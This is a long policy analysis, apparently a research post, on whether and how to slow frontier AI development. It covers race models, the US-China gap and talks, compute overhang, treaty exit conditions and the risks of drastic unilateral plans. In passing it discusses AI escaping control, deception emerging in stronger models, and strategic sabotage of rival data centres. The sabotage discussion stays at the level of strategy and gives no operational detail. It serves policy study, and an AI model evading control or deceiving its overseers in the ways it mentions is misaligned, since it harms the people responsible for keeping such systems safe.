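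In the model, a pause removes all the danger, and after both states pause, one of them still wins the race safely. These assumptions are generous to pausing, and a pause of this kind is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban that might last for decades.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control over AI as more damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the safety institutes that several countries set up. Much of this evidence is American or British, so we can infer little from it about how China's leaders rate the danger. Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

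### Where the models break down

These models assume that the players agree about the danger, but in practice they may not, and one sceptic is enough to start a race. Suppose that in Grace's original game one player thinks the chance of destruction is 10 per cent and the other thinks it is 60. The first will build whatever the second does. The second would hold back if the first did, but knows that it won't, and so builds too, even though it thinks destruction is more likely than not. Carlsmith points out that a sceptical player might not even want an agreement in which everyone slows down, because it sees nothing to gain from one.

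Trust is harder with more players. In Grace's game at *p* = 0.5, a player had to be 80 per cent sure that the other would hold back. If five independent rivals are each 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that they all will is only 59 per cent. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding countries would narrow the range of conditions in which a moratorium is stable. Each country also contains companies, parties and officials with their own goals.

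Each side also has trouble knowing whether the other has kept its word. In a stag hunt, good inspections might be almost enough, since neither side wants to cheat once it knows the other isn't cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would still want to cheat, so an agreement also needs penalties. MIRI's draft treaty includes both inspections and penalties. Negotiators who don't know which game they are in would be wise to plan for a prisoner's dilemma.

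The models also treat the race as a single choice, but real companies and governments can slow down a little, see what their rivals do and respond. This should make cautious cooperation easier, at least until one side gets too far ahead for the other to respond.

### How far behind China is

American policymakers usually see China as the less careful rival. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, the most capable model in the world has always been American since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely".

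These findings are compatible if Stanford HAI's measure is the difference in test scores. When the best models all score near the top of a test, a company several months behind can appear to have caught up. Stanford HAI warns that tests are not keeping up with progress.

More recent evidence points to a gap of months. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, though Epoch AI wasn't comparing countries. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model called Kimi K3. In the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 benchmark results Moonshot published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Claude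 Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched in June, on only 12. Moonshot chose which results to publish, so they probably overstate how well Kimi K3 compares.

Comparisons of public models also exclude models that companies haven't released. If American companies have stronger ones, their lead is longer than it looks. And if AI is speeding up AI research, as Amodei believes, a gap of four months covers more progress than it used to.

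Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of American diplomacy on AI, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. The most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia under licence is its second-tier H200, and in November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to chips, including those in overseas data centres (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent has an obvious interest in saying that the controls work. But if he is right, Chinese companies would find it hard to use a short American pause to build a long lead.

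An American slowdown of a few weeks or months would therefore probably not give China the lead, especially since Chinese companies learn from American models and would slow somewhat too, but a unilateral halt lasting years very likely would. Some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite a plan by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to pursue it with more than $53 billion of investment.

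### What the two governments have said to each other

Grace pointed out in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from regulating AI, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, because the United States would accept. By 2026 China's leader, Xi, was asking for more coordination, but Trump was not keen. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026) reports that, in China's account of the September summit, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, Xi again urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

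This makes it harder to blame American reluctance entirely on China. But Xi spoke about misuse, security risks and human control, and did not offer to slow down. A country that is behind also has good reason to recommend caution to the country in front, whatever it privately thinks of the danger.

The American and Chinese governments have been building official contacts on AI almost from nothing. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, since the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the Geneva channel did not continue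 after the change of president in Washington.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks. The two countries' teams met in September alongside trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

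At the White House summit a few days later, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and the incident hotline that Amodei praised. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

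Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how the agreement would work. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

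None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, or lets either check what the other is building. An incident channel could still stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and officials who have exchanged testing methods would have less to work out if their leaders ever wanted to limit development. Some Chinese experts also favour starting small. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes one at Tsinghua University who calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends work on narrow problems where the risks are clearly shared, such as evaluation methods and joint exercises.

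### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Threats might restrain countries that can't trust each other's promises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's work on AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence unopposed. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone might die if it didn't, so other states would have good reason to sabotage the project before it was finished.

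Rival states could begin by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt the training data or make the chips fail, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's centrifuges. If that wasn't enough, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is close to hopeless. Data centres above ground can't survive hypersonic missiles, and putting one underground would take three to five times as long to build and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. They believe the great powers are already in this position and only need to recognise it. The result might be a stalemate that delays superintelligence without a treaty.

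They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking. And if neither side could check on the other, each would assume that the other was working in secret.

In Grace's game, with a 20 per cent chance of destruction, building alone is worth 5 units, so both players race. Suppose the other player can wreck the project before it is finished, leaving the builder with a loss of 1 unit. Building alone is no longer worthwhile once sabotage works more than five times in six. The threat of sabotage therefore has to be very reliable to deter building, unless it comes with further punishment. The calculation also assumes that the builder won't retaliate.

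The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. A nuclear deterrent threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on what it believes a research project will soon produce. A state that strikes too early will look like the aggressor and may start a war between nuclear powers, but if it waits too long, the developers may already have copied the model to another site. No single event marks the right moment, since AI research advances through many ordinary training runs and experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds and surveilling rival projects among the hard problems that remain.

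To make the standoff safer, they suggest that states tell one another in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue regimes. They also suggest that states improve their cyberweapons so that they needn't use missiles. Finally, they suggest that states accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that can check a project without revealing its secrets, so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only serving customers.

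With those inspections, MAIM looks rather like the agreements it was supposed to replace, because both depend on each country knowing what the other's data centres are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that countries will admit inspectors only if the alternative is sabotage. Carlsmith suggests combining threats with a treaty. Countries that agree to slow down could build their data centres where the other side can easily attack them, in case the agreement breaks down.

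## How much time a slowdown buys and what the time is worth

Even if the leading AI companies slowed down and no careless rival overtook them, they might achieve very little. A slowdown can last much longer than the delay it causes in dangerous capabilities, and researchers may make little progress on safety during that delay. In the AI Futures Project's model, for example, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

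### How long the delays would be

In the project's model, AI does a growing share of AI research and so speeds up its own development. The project's forecasters run the model with and without a given measure, then compare when AI reaches two milestones. The first is the full automation of AI research by systems as good at it as the best people. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate how long superintelligence would be delayed.

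| Waiting period before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures, in the two middle columns, are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might use a series of small upgrades without waiting. The 14-day figures assume the company keeps the rule for as long as AI is speeding up research, but Anthropic has so far adopted it only as an experiment.

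The six-week delay does so little because research goes on while one training run waits. Anthropic's staff can still test new algorithms, prepare better data and give existing models further training, all with help from the AI they already have. They mainly lose six weeks of help from the next model. If that model would make research 5 per cent faster than the current one does, they lose 5 per cent of six weeks, or about two days. (The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and Lifland thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the delay.)

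A waiting period causes more delay because it applies to every new model. Each model arrives a little later because its developers had weaker AI help, and that in turn delays the next one.

Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time as they stand, although he would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially. Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research would gain about a year. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer lag, with companies waiting perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it. A LessWrong post by elifland and romeo (2026), *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, recommends using both methods if that is politically feasible. A cap slows research as soon as it starts, while a lag has more of its effect later, as the gap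 between new and old models grows.

All these delays are relative to a forecast of what would happen without a slowdown, and that forecast is uncertain. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that full automation of AI research would probably arrive in 2027. They had just seen METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

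Another forecaster, ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the model in which AI is slower to learn one skill that researchers need, judging whether a good test result will lead to something useful in the real world. Because this skill is hard to measure, ronbodkin expects AI to improve at it much more slowly than the AI Futures Project does. That change moves the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, compared with five months for the longest delay in the table. If ronbodkin is right, safety researchers have more time than the project fears, but a waiting period would probably add less to it, because the newest models would be contributing less to research anyway.

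### What builds up during a pause

The length of the delay also depends on what happens when a measure ends. If chip factories keep working during a pause, companies could end it with far more computing power than they had at the start, and use it all at once. People call this a compute overhang. Better algorithms can accumulate in the same way.

Suppose governments forbid companies to build models more capable than today's for two years, but don't restrict chip makers or researchers. In ronbodkin's model, the compute available for AI grows by about 180 per cent a year, so after two years companies would have nearly eight times as much. The compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, according to Scher and colleagues, so each chip would also achieve nine times as much. Together, these gains would let companies train a model with about 70 times today's effective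 compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) when the pause ended. Without the pause, they would have reached that level gradually over the two years, with chances to stop and examine each new model along the way.

The size of the jump depends on what governments restrict:

| What governments freeze for two years | Growth in effective compute during the freeze | Possible jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|
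| The size of training runs | 9-fold, from better algorithms | 8-fold, from more chips |
| The capability of models | None | 70-fold, from both |
| Capability and the supply of chips | None | 9-fold, from better algorithms |
| Capability and research on algorithms | None | 8-fold, from more chips |
| All three | None | None |

A limit on the size of training runs, the most common proposal, therefore slows progress without stopping it. MIRI's draft treaty is close to the last row because it restricts training, research on algorithms and the design of better chips, although factories could keep making existing designs.

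These jumps are rough guides. Companies that could not sell better models might buy fewer chips. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so fewer chips would mean slower progress on algorithms. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete, because compute drives both training and the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But the model assumes that AI cannot set off runaway progress through software alone, and many supporters of a slowdown worry that it can. If AI has already doubled the pace of research on algorithms, the threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold, and two years of unused research would be worth about ten times as much as two years of new chips.

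Some kinds of progress do not build up during a pause. Each better model would have helped to build the next, but the pause prevents those models from being built. Companies also can't learn how stronger models fail in use until customers have them. When the pause ends, a large training run still takes time. So developers would probably advance unusually fast for a while without fully catching up to where they would have been without the pause.

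Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. If a company moves its chips from research to serving customers, it can move them back. If it has to wait before using a new model, the finished model is ready when the wait ends. They were responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Under such a limit, researchers could keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Someone might steal those algorithms, or a company that broke the limit might use them to get back close to the original trend very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, but would like it to restrict research on algorithms too.

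Concern about overhang has also influenced the design of waiting periods. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company wait a set time after registering a new model with an auditor before using it internally for anything except safety tests. The company could keep training during the wait, because if it had to stop, better algorithms would accumulate and it would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

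According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a fast rebound requires that someone suddenly lift or evade the limit and that progress be able to return to roughly where it would have been. Governments can avoid lifting a limit suddenly by raising it in small steps, but they have less control over evasion, and a company that breaks the rules will not do it gradually.

Even a sharp rebound need not cancel the delay. Suppose dangerous capabilities are a year away when a two-year pause begins, and progress afterwards runs at four times its usual speed. Companies then cover the remaining year's work in three months, and the dangerous capabilities arrive after 27 months instead of 12. The world gains 15 months, but the final approach to danger shrinks from a year to three months. Larsen and colleagues think an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage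 than the extra time does good. Judging that requires knowing when safety researchers do their best work.

### When safety research is most productive

Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. If he is right that researchers could learn little from the models of 2023, they may have a similar but smaller problem learning about the models of 2028 from those of 2026. New forms of deception, for example, might appear only in more capable systems. Time late in development would then be much more valuable than time now.

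In the example above, researchers without a pause have 12 months with steadily improving models. With the pause, they have 24 months with today's models and three with the improving ones. If a month with the improving models is worth more than about 2.7 months with today's, the pause leaves them having done less useful work, even though the danger arrives 15 months later. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it surely varies between kinds of research. Someone trying to make a model's decisions readable has plenty to do with existing models, but someone testing whether a more capable model will hide its intentions has to wait for one.

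This favours slowing down near the point of danger, if anyone can tell where that is. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time an absolute pause that precisely. A pause that comes too early freezes AI at a stage when extra effort does less good, and keeps people from finding out where the critical stage lies. The essay favours measures that governments can adjust as they learn more, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate or an adjustable tax. This seems right as long as the measures take effect quickly. Amodei fears that catastrophically capable agents could exist within a year, and a government that waited to learn more might still be writing the rules when they appeared.

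People also disagree about how long the work would take. Amodei's year or two is meant to greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI did much of the research.

The two sides are partly talking about different targets. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and research halves it every year, two years brings it down to 5 per cent, which is a great reduction. Getting it down to 0.1 per cent takes between seven and eight years. On those figures, Amodei and Lifland could both be right. But Amodei also wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects a pause, so he presumably either expects research to move faster than Lifland does or would accept a higher final risk. If research removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, two years lowers it from 20 per cent to about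 16, and getting to 0.1 per cent takes about 50 years.

Those two rates of progress lead to very different policies, and the evidence does not settle which is closer to the truth. Given that uncertainty, a slowdown that governments can extend would be better than a delay of fixed length, because they could first see how much researchers learn in the first year. Governments would have to decide in advance how much learning is enough to end the slowdown, since companies with a finished model waiting will tend to interpret any results as encouraging.

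### Research during a halt

Carlsmith points out that the most extreme halt, which shuts down AI development, can fail to allow the alignment research it was meant to buy time for. He thinks automated alignment research is especially important because human researchers are scarce and slow. AI systems could do years of human work in much less time, but only if people are allowed to build and run them.

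The problem with any cap on capabilities research is that much safety work also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean would count all such work as capabilities research, which would close a loophole but also limit useful safety research.

Lifland and colleagues suggested a way round the problem in August. Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for everything else. They would publish all the code and results from the safety research compute, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to judge whether the work was really safety research. A company that used this compute to build a better model would have to share its discoveries with its competitors.

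Publishing discoveries removes the commercial reason to cheat, but the discoveries can still be dangerous. A method that makes models more capable would reach every rival, including those in countries that had not agreed to slow down. An independent party would also have to judge exceptions, since a company might say that its most valuable results were too dangerous to publish.

A waiting period handles this better than its short delay suggests, because safety researchers can study a stronger model before it contributes to further progress. The main limitation is that the wait may be too short. annawang notes that more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or when one model works on a task for a long time, and that the wait should possibly grow as models improve. A waiting period also doesn't prevent the company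 from training a model too dangerous to test, so the company must be able to contain the model while researchers study it.

### How a halt could end

A halt that ends at the wrong time could lose most of its value, yet its supporters have written much more about the restrictions than about how to lift them. In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke looked for guidance in eight agreements on weapons and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None listed specific achievements that would end the whole treaty. They mostly explained how a country could leave.

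Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the compute used for training, then raises the cap in steps as certain conditions are met. A good condition would reflect the real level of danger and would be easy to verify. It would also leave governments some control over their own affairs, and ideally something like it would have worked before. None of the options does well on every count. The ratings here are Finke's:

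| Condition for loosening the limits | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Companies can prepare to race when it arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Safe behaviour by permitted models says little about stronger ones |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Governments may not want to create anything so powerful |
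| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts do not agree on how much is enough |

Progress in safety is hard to write into a treaty as a condition for loosening its limits. Governments could ask a council of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe with and without the agreement, but they might disagree with its answer, or with the weight it gave to unemployment as against extinction. They could instead set a practical test. Finke describes one in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a well-defended model. They often succeeded on individual questions, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When anyone could take part, several people found ways to do so within five days. A treaty that had made the first result its condition would have loosened its limits because of defences that were about to fail.

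Finke would therefore leave the exact conditions for lifting the limits until later. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would work out what had to be true before development could safely continue. Its proposals would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and would need the member countries' approval. If the members couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two more years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments unsure of the right measures committed to research first. AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, so Finke would impose the restrictions from the start and postpone only the rules for lifting them.

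The plan gives experts time to learn before they write the test, and the deadline reassures governments that they are not committing to a permanent halt. But the deadline also means that the halt ends by default. A country that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire, whether or not anyone had learned to build superintelligence safely. The 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute has the opposite weakness, since opponents of AI could keep its ban in place by withholding their consent. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of members might be enough to move on, which would make deadlock less likely but would not help if the United States and China disagreed.

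Members could also leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to match the leaders and started building a data centre for them, members would have time to respond. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice and makes the departing country give up or disable its large clusters first. Finke does not require departing countries to give up or disable clusters, and would drop the right to withdraw altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. With only four months' warning, each government would want its chips and algorithms ready in case the other left, so both would have reason to build up the overhang that makes a sudden end dangerous.

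## Whether any strategy that might work should be tried

Every plan for a long slowdown could fail in several ways. People who expect AI to kill everyone often reply that a plan with poor odds is still better than none, which is roughly what lc argued on LessWrong in 2022. This is a good argument for plans that would do little harm if they failed. But some failures would leave the world in more danger than before, and the people most eager to try a plan are often those who have underestimated that danger.

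### Why lc favoured delay

lc began with Israel, which fears that Iran would use a nuclear weapon against it. Israel has built systems that shoot down missiles, but it is a small country and can't rely on defence alone. It has therefore also tried to delay Iran's nuclear programme by getting its allies to impose sanctions, sabotaging facilities and encouraging Iranian scientists to defect. Israeli strategists would not be impressed to hear that Iran will get the bomb eventually. That day may never come, or may come after everyone now living in Israel has died. Even if it comes soon, every day until then is a gain for the people who live there.

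Many LessWrong readers thought that AGI, whoever built it, would be worse than an Iranian bomb, and some had almost no hope for alignment research. lc compared them to people working only on missile defence. Alignment research is meant to prevent or delay a catastrophe, and a mathematical theory of intelligent agents is only one possible way to do that. lc concluded that the more pessimistic people are about alignment, the more time they should spend on slowing AI down, for example by persuading researchers to stop or by supporting nonviolent resistance.

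lc had already tried persuasion on EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that built large language models like OpenAI's and released them openly. In the group's online chat, lc found that many members already shared the worries about AGI. They answered lc's criticism with a standard post defending their approach. lc replied that the post made no sense, then argued politely with the researcher Leo Gao and a few others for about an hour. By the end, some members agreed that one of the group's technical posts had been a bad idea, and some admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing exciting work, however dangerous. Soon afterwards, the group started trying to use its models for alignment research.

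lc thought the conversation had probably helped but wasn't sure. The group had hinted at the change beforehand, in the same post it used to defend itself, so it might have made the change anyway. lc wasn't even certain that its research had been bringing AGI closer. And these were people who already believed in the danger. One reader pointed out that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind did not, and would probably react badly to hearing that they were hastening everyone's death. lc hoped someone would set up an organisation to test which approaches changed minds and to help researchers find other careers. That seems a sensible experiment, since a polite conversation that fails does little harm.

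However, lc expected such tactics to stop working once few secrets remained, or once everyone knew that AGI would cost somewhere between $1 billion and $10 billion. By 2026 Alibaba alone was planning to spend more than $50 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. A few researchers leaving the field now would probably delay AGI less than they would have in 2022. Anyone who wants a long delay has to influence companies and governments, and mistakes there can do much more damage.

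Grace complained that people accept huge ambitions in alignment work but not in coordination, and this double standard is another argument for trying. She doubts that slowing AI is much harder than the technical task of designing a reasonably safe machine that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone else builds a dangerous one. This is a good reason to work seriously on plans for slowing AI, but not to carry out a bad plan. Alignment researchers do not run an experiment that might well make a model more dangerous just because their problem is hard.

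### How much there is to lose

If the chance of catastrophe without a given plan is *d*, trying the plan can add at most 1 − *d* to the risk, because the worst it can do is make catastrophe certain. When *d* is 0.99, even a terrible plan can raise the risk by only one percentage point, while a perfect one would lower it by 99. When *d* is 0.5, a plan could raise or lower the risk by up to 50 points.

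People who want to try a desperate plan often cite its chance of success without considering that it might do damage. Suppose a campaign has a 5 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 20 percentage points and a 10 per cent chance of raising it by 10, perhaps by wrecking a promising negotiation. The expected benefit (0.05 × 20) and the expected harm (0.1 × 10) are both 1 point, so on average the campaign does not change the risk. If the risk were already 99 per cent (*d* = 0.99), the campaign would be well worth trying, because the risk could rise by only 1 point and the expected harm would shrink to 0.1 points.

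More realistically, a plan does less good when there is little risk left to remove, and less harm when there is little hope left to lose. Suppose it has a chance *q* of removing a share *s* of the risk, and a chance *r* of destroying a share *b* of humanity's chance of survival. It is worth trying when

*qsd* > *rb*(1 − *d*).

Consider a reckless plan with a 2 per cent chance of halving the risk and a 20 per cent chance of halving humanity's chance of survival:

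| Chance of catastrophe without the plan | Expected gain in the chance of survival | Expected loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 points | 0.1 points | +0.89 points |
| 91% | 0.91 points | 0.9 points | About 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 5 points | −4.5 points |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 9 points | −8.9 points |

The same plan is worth trying if the risk of human extinction without it is 99 per cent, but disastrous if that risk is 10 per cent. A group that believes the risk is 99 per cent expects the plan to raise humanity's chance of survival by about 0.9 percentage points. If the risk is actually 50 per cent, the plan will on average lower that chance by 4.5 points, five times as much as the group hoped to gain.

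Modest doubt is enough to reverse the decision. Suppose the group thinks the risk is probably 99 per cent but allows one chance in six that it is 50. The weighted average is just under 91 per cent, and the plan is no longer worth trying. Very pessimistic people have good reason for that much doubt, because many experts disagree with them. Most respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the risk below 10 per cent.

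lc was therefore right that pessimism strengthens the case for delay, and for a plan that can hardly do harm, such as an offer of career advice, the exact value of *d* barely matters. For a plan that could do a lot of harm, it matters enormously.

Someone certain of catastrophe still has something to lose. lc counts every day of delay as a gain for billions of people, so a plan that brings the catastrophe forward by a month takes a month of life from all of them. The calculation also leaves out anyone the plan injures, and whatever its organisers could have achieved with the same time and money. A person who has time for only one of two plans, one with a 3 per cent chance of working and the other with a 1 per cent chance, should not choose the second because it is more dramatic.

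### When many people can act alone

Suppose ten people could each carry out the same drastic plan, and it would in fact do harm. All of them want what is best for everyone. They judge the plan independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, which leaves a 65 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the general formula. If *N* people can each act and each has a chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance that someone acts is

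1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With two people it is 19 per cent, and with twenty it is 88.

Nobody in the example is selfish or unusually careless, but the person with the highest opinion of the plan decides whether it happens, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Winning bidders at auctions tend to overpay for the same reason.

Bostrom and colleagues mention Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. He reportedly said they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, but one person was enough, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

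The 65 per cent figure is too high for ten people who read the same forum, because they don't judge independently. If they shared all their information and blind spots, the chance that anyone acted would fall to 10 per cent, but if one of them made the mistake, all ten would.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good may still do so, but make themselves less likely to, by enough to cancel the bias. They can pool their evidence, hold a vote, or defer to existing laws and customs. Someone who can't consult the others can imagine being the most optimistic of the group, and ask whether the plan would still look good if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, people's estimates are typically wrong by 1 unit. If two people could act, each should go ahead only when they estimate the benefit at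 more than 0.54 units, and if four could, only when they estimate it at more than 1.

The unilateralist's curse applies to building AI as well as to stopping it. Any company able to build superintelligence can expose the whole world to the risk, and the first to do it may well be one that underestimates the danger. Bostrom and colleagues also apply the curse to anyone who can spoil a joint effort alone, such as a permanent member of the UN Security Council using its veto. A country that refuses to join an AI agreement could be in the same position. Developers and campaigners therefore both have a reason to seek wider agreement before they act. Bostrom and colleagues discuss whether a vote should include everyone an action affects, which for superintelligence would be the entire world.

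History offers obvious counterexamples to the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Scientists and reformers have often done great good against the wishes of nearly everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. But they admit it is unclear whether the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this admission as a serious weakness in their case.

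It also matters a lot who would be harmed by a mistake. Someone who resigns from an AI company in protest mostly risks their own career, while someone who leaks the details of a delicate negotiation between the United States and China might ruin it for everybody. One of lc's readers suggested a reasonable compromise. The reader thought campaigns to talk researchers out of their work were a good idea, but that a well-coordinated group should run them after a lot of planning, rather than individuals acting alone.

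### How attempts backfire

lc doubted that pressure would make matters worse. Iran was already developing nuclear weapons, so discouraging it could hardly make it more determined, and lc expected the same of AI laboratories. A reader disagreed about Iran, citing the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, whose models predicted that sanctions would destroy the domestic opposition to nuclear weapons. AI researchers who feel under attack might likewise stop listening to later and better arguments.

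A campaign can also win one political party's support and lose the other's. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a long slowdown would have to survive several changes of president. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months. People who expect catastrophe within a few years may think they have no time to win over both parties. But if they are wrong about the timing, they may have turned half the country against a policy that needs to last for decades.

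Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that campaigners inspired the very companies they now want to stop by telling people that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI.

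Some people foresaw this. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of what is now MIRI, whether their warnings might speed up AI research. Both thought it entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

He expects campaigners to repeat the mistake with governments. He thinks that if they convince officials in Washington that AI will decide humanity's future, the government will develop it for military use, as it has with other powerful technologies. He also thinks urgency makes campaigners rush to do "something—anything", which opportunists exploit. Many people worried about extinction stopped calling their work "AI safety" after groups with other concerns adopted the name, then saw the same thing happen to "AI alignment".

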